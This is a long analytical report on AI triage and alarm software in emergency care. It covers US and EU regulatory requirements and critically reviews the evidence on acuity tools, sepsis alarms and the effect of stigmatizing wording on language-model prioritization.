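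The model-card and risk-management requirements are both about to end. On October 26, 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification program, released a deregulatory rule called HTI-5 (*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* describes ONC's earlier proposal to remove 34 of the program's 60 criteria. The final rule removes only 14, but Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that it removes both requirements completely.

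ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public commenters opposed the removal. Some replied, as Nonalgorithmic also argues, that the real readers were the hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. Both sides may be right about who read the cards. A nurse with four minutes per patient loses little, because a model card never explained why the software gave her patient a 3, but the committee that approves the tool loses a standard document to compare with the tool's later performance.

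Nonalgorithmic slightly overstates the case when it concludes that the nondiscrimination rule is now the only federal minimum for tools outside FDA device review. A maker that relies on the exclusion for decision support must still enable independent review, and the FDA's recommended disclosures overlap heavily with the old model cards. But the FDA does not check those disclosures before the software goes on sale, so a hospital that wants the 31 attributes should write them into the purchase contract and require updates whenever the model changes.

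### Two routes to high-risk status in the EU

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies its main requirements to systems it classifies as high-risk. A triage tool can qualify because of its use or its status as a medical device.

Annex III of the AI Act (European Union, 2024) lists high-risk uses, including software that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for dispatching emergency services, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The entry doesn't distinguish between advice and automation. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people. Profiling includes using personal data to predict someone's health, so a tool that estimates a patient's chance of needing intensive care can't use the exemption.

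The word "emergency" limits the entry, so software that sorts routine referrals to a back-pain clinic probably falls outside it. However, another entry covers public authorities' decisions about eligibility for services, including healthcare. The European Commission gives software that evaluates people's eligibility for preventive screening, such as mammograms, as an example of a high-risk system.

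AI software is also high-risk under the AI Act if it is a medical device that an independent body must assess before sale. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally belongs to class IIa or higher and therefore needs this assessment. An emergency acuity tool will often be high-risk both as a medical device and as a system for emergency patient triage. Software that reorders scans is more likely to qualify only as a device, unless its use amounts to emergency patient triage.

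The two routes have different start dates, both of which lawmakers postponed in July 2026 through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the amended *Article 113*, the main requirements apply to Annex III systems from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026, and to medical devices and other regulated products from August 2, 2028, instead of August 2027. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary, explains that the technical standards that companies needed to demonstrate compliance were not ready. A tool that qualifies by both routes should probably meet the earlier date, since the wording of Article 113 does not exempt Annex III systems that are also devices.

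According to Cooley, a maker that lawfully placed one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date may keep supplying that model without meeting the requirements, provided the design does not change significantly. A hospital that buys a copy in 2029 could therefore get a system the requirements don't cover. Systems intended for public authorities must meet them by August 2, 2030 at the latest, which may matter to public hospitals.

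### What makers and hospitals will have to do

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design a high-risk system so that the hospital can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients. They must also describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable". That phrase makes it hard to argue that every triage tool must explain its output for every patient, though a score with no guidance on its meaning would surely not comply.

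Under Article 14, makers must also enable people to oversee the system effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when something goes wrong, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The European Union expects human oversight in urgent settings where the FDA assumes that a professional won't have time to review the reasoning. The two positions are compatible, because a nurse who knows that a tool performs poorly for patients over 80 can override it without knowing how it reached a particular score.

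Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the system is on the Annex III list and makes or assists decisions about patients, the hospital must also tell those patients it is using the system. Giving staff too little time to use an override button would be hard to reconcile with these duties, even if the button were perfectly designed.

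Makers of AI medical devices worry about having to prove the same thing under two laws. The European Union's Omnibus allows some AI Act requirements for regulated products to be limited where device law already protects people at least as well. The Commission has until August 2, 2027, to adopt the detailed rules. The limits could apply to Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so they could reduce the maker's duties on transparency and the design of oversight, but not the hospital's duties under Article 26.

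A separate transparency duty has applied to chatbots since August 2026. Their makers must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This duty doesn't entitle a patient to know why a symptom chatbot told her to stay at home.

### A patient's right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the hospital based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal effects or affects the patient in a similarly significant way. The patient must also consider that the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the right.

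A patient could use Article 86 even if a nurse made the final choice, because the decision does not have to be fully automated. The hospital owes the explanation even if its supplier has not made one easy to produce. But the right does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, so a patient whose scan waited behind nine others might have no claim. A patient given the wrong acuity level by an emergency department might have one.

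A patient who invoked Article 86 before December 2027 would probably have difficulty enforcing it. The right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until then. The Omnibus did not expressly postpone Article 86 itself, which is in a part of the Act that began to apply in August 2026.

### When data-protection law treats triage as automated

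The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and the AI Act leaves it largely unchanged. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. European data-protection authorities list decisions about access to health services as an example of such significant effects. They also require human involvement to be more than token.

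The exceptions are unusually narrow for health data. The hospital needs suitable safeguards and either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The usual legal ground for using health data to provide care is not enough. An unconscious patient can't consent, and consent from a patient in severe pain may not be freely given if refusing means a longer wait. A European hospital would therefore usually need specific legislation to let software assign emergency patients to queues by itself.

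In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and sold the scores to lenders. It argued that the lenders made the decisions, but a poor score led them to refuse a loan almost every time. A hospital might similarly argue that its triage software produces only a score and that a nurse makes the decision.

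If courts apply the same reasoning to triage, a recommended level could count as an automated decision in a department where nurses nearly always follow it. The analogy is limited because a nurse can see the patient's condition directly, while a lender may know the applicant only through a file. The court set no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong, so a hospital would need evidence that its nurses assess patients themselves.

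Where Article 22 applies, patients can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The court explained this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to submit the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests.

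For a triage patient, such an explanation might be: "The software put you at level 3. If your heart rate had been above 110, it would have put you at level 2." A hospital could produce this by rerunning the model with different values, without interpreting its internal weights.

In November 2025, the Commission also proposed rewording Article 22, so hospitals planning to automate triage should check the wording in force before relying on these details.

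### One acuity tool in Boston and Dublin

Suppose a company sells the same tool to emergency departments in Boston and Dublin. The tool suggests an acuity level based on the patient's age, main complaint, medical problems and one set of vital signs, and the nurse can accept or change it.

In Boston, the tool analyzes no images or repeated measurements and uses only ordinary medical information. It is less clear whether it meets the criterion on recommendations, because it suggests a single level, and a level is neither a diagnosis nor a treatment. The main obstacle is the criterion on independent review, because the tool is meant for patients who may need care within minutes. The company should therefore expect the FDA to regard it as a device. If the company claims the exclusion anyway, the hospital should ask for its reasons in writing, including why the company believes triage is not time-critical.

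In Dublin, the same tool is an emergency triage system under Annex III of the AI Act and very likely a medical device. If it is a new model, the Act's main requirements apply from December 2027. The company must supply usable instructions and design the tool so that people can oversee it, and the hospital must train its nurses and tell patients that it uses the software. Device law and the GDPR already apply. Article 22 of the GDPR probably doesn't cover the tool as long as the nurses form their own judgment.

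Small changes to the product can alter these answers considerably.

| Change to the tool | Boston | Dublin |
|---|---|---|
| It rechecks vital signs every hour in the waiting room | Also fails the criterion on images and signals | Still high-risk |
| It assigns the level itself unless a nurse objects | More clearly a device, since it replaces her judgment | Article 22 probably applies if nurses rarely intervene |
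| It advises patients at home | A device, though the FDA may not enforce the rules for low-risk functions | Probably a medical device; whether it counts as emergency triage is debatable |
| It sorts referrals for chronic back pain | Probably no enforcement, if the tool meets the other criteria | Probably outside the emergency entry, but high-risk as a device from August 2028 |

Suppose that in 2028 a triage tool suggests level 3 for a 28-year-old woman with abdominal pain. The nurse accepts the suggestion, and the patient waits 90 minutes with a ruptured ectopic pregnancy. In Boston, the tool's status as a medical device would give her no right to an explanation of the suggestion. In Dublin, she could ask the hospital under Article 86 of the AI Act to explain the software's role and the main reasons for the decision. The hospital might answer that the software estimated a low risk from her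 age, complaint and vital signs, and that the nurse saw the recommendation and agreed. If records showed that the nurse had accepted every recommendation that night within two seconds, the patient could also argue that the software had made the decision, and ask under the GDPR how it had used her heart rate of 120.

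## Results in emergency departments

Three US emergency departments began using TriageGO, the acuity tool that Levin and colleagues describe, between 2021 and 2023. Taylor and colleagues reported the results in *NEJM AI* in 2025. After the departments adopted the tool, nurses identified more of the patients who needed critical care, and patients spent less time in the department. The tool's contribution to these changes is much less clear.

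### TriageGO before and after

TriageGO recommends a triage level and explains the recommendation in words, and the nurse makes the final choice. Across 174,648 visits, Taylor and colleagues compared the 180 days before each department adopted the tool with the 180 days after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Critical-care patients whom nurses identified | 78.8% | 83.1% |
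| Visits at level 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Visits at level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Visits at level 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

Nurses did not get better at identifying patients who needed emergency surgery, but they missed fewer who needed critical care. If 3% of 10,000 visits were by patients who needed critical care, nurses would have missed about 64 of those 300 patients before and 51 after. At that rate, each department would have found one extra patient every four or five days. The gain is modest, but worthwhile if the extra patients got treatment sooner.

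A department can always find more critically ill patients by calling more people urgent, as the earlier threshold example showed. That doesn't seem to have happened here, because the share of visits at levels 1 and 2 fell. The main change was that many more patients were assigned to levels 4 and 5, the least urgent. Those patients can often use a fast-track area, which probably helped shorten stays.

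The low-acuity share may also have risen because more patients came in with minor complaints. In the same table, total visits grew by nearly 8,000, while visits at levels 1 and 2 hardly changed (about 22,770 before and 22,720 after). If most of the additional patients had minor complaints, the share would have risen even if nurses had triaged exactly as before. This can't explain the whole increase, since level 3 visits fell by about 4,500, but it could explain a sizable part of it.

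The timing of the rollout, which ran from May 19, 2021, to April 4, 2023, also complicates the before-and-after comparison. If the first department started on the first date, its "before" period was a pandemic winter and its "after" period was the following summer and fall. If the last department started on the last date, its comparison was also between a winter and a summer. Patients' conditions vary by season, with more pneumonia in winter and more sprained ankles in summer. Taylor and colleagues adjusted for differences between the periods, which reduced the time saved from 19 minutes to 15.6, but they could adjust only for differences that had been recorded.

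With roughly 2,500 critical-care patients in each period, a rise of 4.3 percentage points would rarely occur by chance. However, a large sample does not rule out the effects of seasonal differences or of the training and attention that usually come with new software.

Using critical care to judge the tool's accuracy also has a weakness, because critical care includes intensive care, and a patient's triage level might influence whether doctors send her there. If doctors watch level 2 patients more closely and admit more of them to intensive care, the tool will look more accurate partly because staff acted on its advice.

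Some accounts of the study make stronger claims than its design supports. Xi (2026) attributes the gains to the tool in the title of a summary for clinicians, *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI) led to improved*.

### What the extra visits were worth

Levin and colleagues used the same visits to estimate the tool's financial value. The group includes Taylor and employees of Danaher, which sells the tool, so its analysis does not independently confirm the earlier results. Hospital revenue rose by $15.4 million between the two periods. Of that, $12.6 million was additional margin if most of an emergency department's costs are fixed, but only $0.9 million was if every visit costs the same amount to provide.

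Both figures include all the growth in visits, which was 9.6% after the researchers excluded patients who left early. The adjusted reduction in length of stay was only 5%, which in the researchers' model of a full department makes room for about 5% more patients. Something else, such as patients returning after the pandemic, therefore probably accounts for nearly half of the growth. A hospital that wants to use the $12.6 million in a business case should at least halve it and check that it has patients waiting to fill the space.

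### Did agreeing with the tool make nurses better?

Taylor and colleagues also compared nurses by how often they agreed with TriageGO. Nurses who frequently agreed with the tool outperformed it, and those who agreed less often did worse. This comparison alone does not show that the second group would do better by agreeing more.

But the same pattern would appear even if no nurse had looked at the screen. Suppose the only choice is between urgent and not urgent, and the tool is right 80% of the time. Working without it, one nurse is right 90% of the time and another 65%. If their mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, the better nurse will agree with it in 74% of cases and the weaker one in 59%. The better nurse agrees more because accurate judgments tend to match. She is also more accurate than the tool, although she hasn't used it.

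The shifts a nurse works could also produce the pattern. On Saturday nights, she may see more patients who are drunk, confused or unable to describe their symptoms. These cases are harder for both her and the software, so she makes more errors and disagrees with it more often. Moving her to Tuesday mornings would raise both her accuracy and her agreement rate.

A nurse who always agreed with the tool would score exactly as well as the tool, so the nurses who agreed often and still beat it must have done so through the cases in which they overruled it. If a manager responded to these nurses' results by setting a target for agreement, nurses might give up the overrides that made the best of them better than the software.

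A hospital could test the effect of the advice directly by asking nurses to record their own triage level first, then showing the recommendation for only a random half of patients. The nurses' first levels would show how well each nurse triaged unaided, and the difference between the halves would show what the recommendation added. Recording a level twice would take time, so this makes more sense as a study of a few weeks than as a permanent routine.

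### Better comparisons than before and after

A before-and-after study cannot separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes at about the same time. The usual remedy is to compare the department with a similar one that did not get the tool. If the median stay falls by 19 minutes in the department with the tool and by 12 minutes in the one without it, the tool's effect is closer to 7 minutes than to 19. A staggered rollout makes this comparison possible because some departments get the tool before others, but three departments are very few to compare.

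Randomization is stronger because it doesn't depend on finding a similar department. In triage, however, randomizing individual patients has two problems. A nurse may apply what they learn from one patient's recommendation to the next patient. Patients also share a queue, so moving one up makes others wait longer, including those in the comparison group. Randomizing whole departments, or weeks within a department, is usually better. With enough departments, a health system can randomize the order in which they get the tool, so that all of them eventually get it.

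Before-and-after studies are still useful. They can reveal serious harm, such as a sudden rise in deaths among patients at levels 4 and 5, and they describe a working department, interruptions included. But a hospital is mistaken if it treats a modest improvement in such a study as proof of an effect.

### What 27 studies add

*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning Compared With Conventional Triage* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI triage, remote triage and related tools published by the end of 2025. The review doesn't include Taylor and colleagues' study, but it does include an earlier before-and-after study of AI triage by Hinson and colleagues. The reviewers rated that study at serious risk of bias because it had no comparison group and other things may have changed over time. The only randomized trial among the 27 tested remote triage,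 not a machine-learning tool.

The review's main result, a pooled area under the curve of 0.874 (95% confidence interval 0.845 to 0.898) for predicting critical illness in adults, comes from only four of its studies, published between 2018 and 2021. In each of the four, the model's area under the curve was higher than that of ordinary triage, by 0.065 to 0.120. Because results varied between studies, the reviewers would expect a model in a new setting to score anywhere from 0.803 to 0.922. They checked 14 prediction-model studies for bias and rated only one as low risk.

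An area under the curve of 0.874 is good ranking, but several things have to go right before it helps anyone.

Predicted risks need to be close to the actual risks. If a model predicts twice the true risk for every patient, the ranking and the area under the curve stay the same, but a 5% cut-off catches patients whose true risk is as low as 2.5%, and urgent beds fill with people who could have waited. Ashour and colleagues found that many studies reported too little about whether predicted risks matched actual ones.

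The software also has to give staff information they don't already have. Ranking a patient in cardiac arrest above one with a sore finger improves a model's measured accuracy, but no nurse needs help with that decision. The important test is how the model performs on patients whom nurses would otherwise misjudge. Staff then have to act on the recommendation, and acting sooner has to improve the patient's chances.

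In MARS-ED, a randomized trial at Maastricht University Medical Center in the Netherlands, internal medicine doctors treated emergency patients with or without a machine-learning risk score. The score ranked patients well, with an area under the curve of 0.84. But according to ReachMD, a medical news outlet, it changed the treatment plan for only 1 of the 644 patients whose doctors could see it. Admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar in both groups.

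The doctors saw the score after they had assessed the patient and made a preliminary plan, so it had less chance to influence them than a triage level suggested to a nurse when the patient arrives. Showing a score late protects a doctor's independent judgment but makes the score easier to ignore. The trial is therefore weak evidence against triage tools, but strong evidence that an accurate score does not necessarily change care.

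Ashour and colleagues also modelled the possible effects of AI triage. They projected 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. If each false alarm took three minutes to check, 120 would take six hours of staff time. Most hospitals would gladly spend that time to find 12 more critically ill patients.

These patient numbers are estimates, which the reviewers calculated from each model's sensitivity and specificity and the share of patients who were critically ill. Where a study gave no share, they usually assumed 5% to 10% of visits. The estimates depend heavily on this share, so the 4.3-point improvement at the TriageGO sites comes to 13 patients per 10,000 visits if 3% need critical care, but 43 if 10% do. The calculation leaves out how nurses respond to the advice.

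*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, another 2026 review, covered 14 studies and found no prospective or randomized trials and no evidence of direct clinical benefit, such as fewer deaths. It warns that very high scores can be a bad sign. One model's area under the curve of 0.991 may mean that the model was fitted to quirks of its data, or that its inputs included information from later in the visit that would not have been available at triage.

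### The Istanbul study and its missing deaths

One study, Boğa's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (2026), reports fewer deaths with triage software. In October 2024, nurses at a public hospital in Istanbul triaged 6,000 adults with software from the company Infermedica, 6,000 with the Emergency Severity Index and 6,000 with the Manchester Triage System. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with the software than with the Manchester system (odds ratio 0.39). Boğa reports no financial ties to the developers.

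That result would justify every hospital buying the software if it came from a sound randomized trial, so how patients ended up in each group matters.

Boğa describes the study as randomized in some places and observational in others. A randomized trial has to assign patients to a method when they arrive, but Boğa reports that an algorithm picked the 18,000 from all eligible visits during the study period and then divided them among the three methods. It is hard to see how a nurse could have used the assigned method on a patient whose visit was already over. Some exclusions also depend on later events, such as a second visit during the same three weeks. The ethics committee approved the study in June 2025, seven months after the last patient, as an analysis of routine data with no intervention beyond standard care. However, the hospital's standard triage used a three-color scale, which was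 not one of the methods compared.

The groups also don't look randomly assigned. Boğa classified all patients by the same definition of risk, based on vital signs, symptoms and preliminary diagnosis. About 10% of the software group were at "poor" risk, compared with 20% of the Manchester group. With 6,000 patients in each group, random assignment would practically never produce a gap that large. Either the Manchester patients were sicker from the start, or the triage method influenced the risk category, in which case the category can't be used to show that the groups were alike. The "poor" category is also puzzling because it covers patients with severely abnormal vital signs or a need for immediate treatment, and the study was supposed to have excluded patients with unstable vital signs or a need for immediate lifesaving treatment.

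The article's tables don't list deaths, but the odds ratio for death has a confidence interval of 0.32 to 0.47, which is narrow enough to require a lot of them. A rough calculation gives about 150 deaths in the software group and 370 in the Manchester group, or 2.5% and 6.2% of patients. Adding the third group brings the total to around 760 deaths in 23 days. The study covered about a quarter of the hospital's emergency visits and excluded the most unstable patients. In most emergency departments, far fewer than 1% of patients die before they leave.

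The size of the effect is also hard to believe. On these figures, using the software instead of the Manchester system would have prevented one death for every 27 patients nurses triaged. The average wait for a doctor was 15 minutes in one group and 35 in the other. Twenty minutes can be critical for a patient with a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, but that difference is unlikely to have saved one in 27 patients in a population that did not include the most unstable ones.

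Smaller details raise further doubts:

- Two doctors reviewed 300 charts per group for triage errors, but the article reports 57, 130 and 162 errors out of 6,000. The matching rates would mean about 3, 7 and 8 errors in the charts actually reviewed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.
- About 12,800 patients answered the satisfaction survey, but the results table lists 6,000 in each group.
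- Satisfaction scores ran from 8 to 10 with the software, 7 to 9 with the Emergency Severity Index and 6 to 8 with the Manchester system. The averages and spreads are almost exactly what would result if equal numbers of patients had given each of the three possible scores. Real surveys nearly always include a few furious people and a few delighted ones.
- As printed, the definition of patients who "recovered" includes those who died in the department. This is presumably an editing error.

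Some of this may have ordinary explanations, and Boğa cautions that the results can't establish cause. But a hospital should disregard the odds ratio of 0.39 until independent researchers have examined the patient-level data.

### One detail that lowers a patient's priority

The tools so far mostly use fixed fields such as age, heart rate and main complaint. Large language models can also read the notes, so the way someone describes a patient can affect the result. Jarrett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization*, which appeared in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*.

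The researchers used real records from two academic hospitals, Beth Israel Deaconess in Massachusetts and Stanford in California. They paired patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated, and asked three open-source models which patient in each pair should have priority. When given only neutral clinical information, all three models chose the right patient well above chance, according to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), a news release from the researchers' university. The researchers then added one detail to the record of the patient who later deteriorated and asked again.

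Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports that describing that patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department turned the model's choice away from her in up to 9.4% of comparisons. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. The frequent-visitor label did some harm in every model and at both hospitals. The team ran 221,556 comparisons in total, with 18 kinds of detail.

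Stigmatizing wording had a larger harmful effect than neutral wording in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The two versions, which Alexander presents as different phrasings of the same idea, sometimes describe different medical situations. One pair contrasts "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with a note of active heroin injection that day. Recent injection is if anything a reason for more concern, since it carries risks of overdose and serious infection. Part of the difference may therefore reflect the change in facts as well as tone. It is still troubling that a model would lower a patient's priority in response to the more dangerous fact.

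Jarrett and colleagues found that adding a patient's race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harm, which is encouraging but not conclusive. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested language models for bias by combinations of sex and race in emergency triage. Its preprint, *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025), reports that many prominent models favored some groups over others, and that models tended to avoid assigning the most urgent level. The two teams used different models and tests, and Jarrett and colleagues found that their results depended heavily on the model.

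The experiment compared pairs of written cases outside a working emergency department, and no nurse was involved. Nurses can hold the same prejudices about "frequent flyers", so a nurse reviewing the output might not correct the error and might even find it reassuring. Software that uses only fixed fields isn't necessarily safe either. TriageGO's inputs include a patient's active medical problems, which could include a psychiatric diagnosis or a drug addiction.

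A hospital can run this kind of test without knowing how the model works. It takes the records of past patients who deteriorated, adds or removes one detail, and counts how often the recommended level changes. An explanation with each recommendation might never reveal the problem, because a nurse sees one patient at a time and would have no reason to wonder what the software would have recommended without the 17 previous visits in the record.

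### What to ask about any such study

A hospital considering a triage tool will usually get a short summary that includes a percentage. These questions should help the hospital judge how meaningful that percentage is.

1. How did patients come to be in each group, and how ill were they on arrival? If assignment was random, the groups should look alike before anyone uses the tool.
2. What else changed during the study? The same months a year earlier are a cheap comparison, and a similar department without the tool is a better one.
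3. How many patients died, needed critical care or were missed? Ask for the counts as well as the ratios, and work out the result per 10,000 visits.
4. What did staff do differently? If nobody's place in the queue, treatment or waiting time changed, the software can hardly have helped.
5. What happened to the patients whom the tool moved down? Look for intensive care, return visits and deaths among those at levels 4 and 5, particularly if that group grew.
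6. Did some patients do worse while the average improved? Results by age, language and psychiatric history are a reasonable minimum.
7. Who paid for the study, who held the data, and who works for the seller? A vendor's involvement doesn't make the findings wrong, but it is a good reason to want a second study from somebody else.
8. Did the study test the version now on sale, with the same thresholds? If the vendor has changed either, the hospital needs new results, preferably from its own patients.

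## Results of alarms and image-sorting software

Alarms and image-sorting software direct attention before any clinician has judged the case. Researchers have tested several of these systems in randomized trials with tens of thousands of patients. Acuity tools still lack such trials. The results were mixed, and some of the most widely used alarms have weaker evidence.

### A sepsis alarm that followed doctors' suspicions

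Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis alarm called the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations and found an area under the curve of 0.63, far below what Epic had reported. The model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alarms were correct, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalizations, so the model detected roughly 900 of 2,700 cases and wrongly flagged about 6,000 other hospitalizations.

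Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise.

The model's alarms could also be correct but come too late to give doctors new information, because its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors usually order once they suspect an infection. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. These figures are probably areas under the curve, in which case 53% is close to random ranking. Staff at one major health system acknowledged only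 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

### TREWS and the alarms that got a quick answer

Commentators often contrast Epic's model with the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) from Johns Hopkins University. At clinicians' request, its developers made it alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction, which gives up some warning time to avoid false alarms. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS detected 82% of sepsis cases at five hospitals, and that 38% of the alerts that staff evaluated were confirmed cases.

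Adams and colleagues (2022) then studied deaths among 6,877 sepsis patients at those hospitals. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). The study did not randomize how quickly clinicians responded, although Scientific American described the results as suggesting that TREWS reduced mortality, and the 2026 commentary calls the study a trial that showed this reduction.

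Suppose 1,000 patients have textbook sepsis, with fever and low blood pressure, and 10% of them die. Another 1,000 have confusing signs, and 20% die. Clinicians confirm the alert promptly for 80% of the textbook patients but only 40% of the others. Mortality is then 13.3% among patients with a prompt confirmation and 17.5% among the rest, a gap of 4.2 points, even though faster confirmation didn't change any patient's risk of death. Adams and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences between patients, but records may not show how confusing a case looked at the bedside. The bias could also go the other way if staff respond faster to the patients closest to death.

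Even without confounding, the comparison would show only the value of responding quickly to an alarm. To measure the value of the alarm itself, researchers need similar patients whose clinicians never saw an alarm.

### Epic's second attempt

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that each hospital can tune to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The new model's area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It stayed between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before staff had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, so the new model's accuracy does not depend only on signs that staff already suspected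 sepsis. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organizations still ran the original.

The model still produces many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The model recalculates every patient's score every 15 minutes, so a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. Checking them all would take one to two hours per case, at three minutes per alert. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

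The cut-off score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan used Emory's cut-off, it would miss many more patients.

The 60% also excludes some patients. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as undetected, the model detected about 42% of cases there. Staff may have recognized many of these patients without help, but a hospital shouldn't assume that the alarm covers them.

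Wong and colleagues did not study whether the alarm saves lives. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a 2026 preprint on Epic's sepsis alarm in one health system, reports that mortality was 1.21% after clinicians could see the scores, a third lower than the 1.82% predicted by a statistical model of earlier patients. However, antibiotic use and sepsis also became less common. The alarm works by prompting earlier antibiotics, so it is unlikely to have reduced deaths much while staff gave fewer of them. The later patients were probably less ill in ways that the model did not account for. The later period also ran only from August to December.

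Longer records help separate an alarm's effect from improvements already under way. *Digital innovation in healthcare* examined 718,000 patients at four English hospital groups between 2010 and 2020. The odds of death fell by 5% to 12% after the groups introduced their systems. Once the researchers allowed for existing trends, the reduction remained significant in two of the three groups that introduced sepsis screening tools.

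### Alarms that reduced deaths in randomized trials

The CONCERN Early Warning System looks for signs that a nurse is worried. A nurse who senses that something is wrong tends to check the patient more often and write more notes, sometimes before the vital signs change much. CONCERN turns these patterns into an hourly risk level, which appears as a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list. Staff can open a page of details, but the system doesn't interrupt them.

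Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues randomly assigned 74 hospital units to show the icon or not, in a trial covering 60,893 encounters (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, 2024; final version in *Nature Medicine*, April 2025). The death rate was 0.55% in units with the icon and 0.95% in the others, or one death avoided for every 250 patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The adjusted risk of death was 35.6% lower with the icon.

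That figure may overstate the benefit because Rossetti and colleagues followed each patient only until the first bad event, which could be death, sepsis, cardiac arrest or an unexpected transfer to intensive care. A patient who was transferred and then died counted only as a transfer. The risk of unexpected transfer was 24.9% higher with CONCERN, so some deaths may have gone uncounted because they followed a transfer. The extra transfers may equally have saved lives by getting patients to intensive care in time. Counting every hospital death, whatever happened first, would settle the question.

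A much simpler alarm also reduced deaths. The SCREEN trial, led from Saudi Arabia, tested an alarm based on a bedside score of breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. Researchers turned the alarm on in 45 wards in random order, and until a ward's turn came, the software recorded its alerts silently. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* reports lower mortality with the visible alarm among 60,055 patients. The absolute effect was small, and Critical Care Reviews recommends weighing it against false alarms and the complications of unnecessary antibiotics.

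*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts measured clinical outcomes as well as accuracy. In one of the three, a randomized trial in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under usual care.

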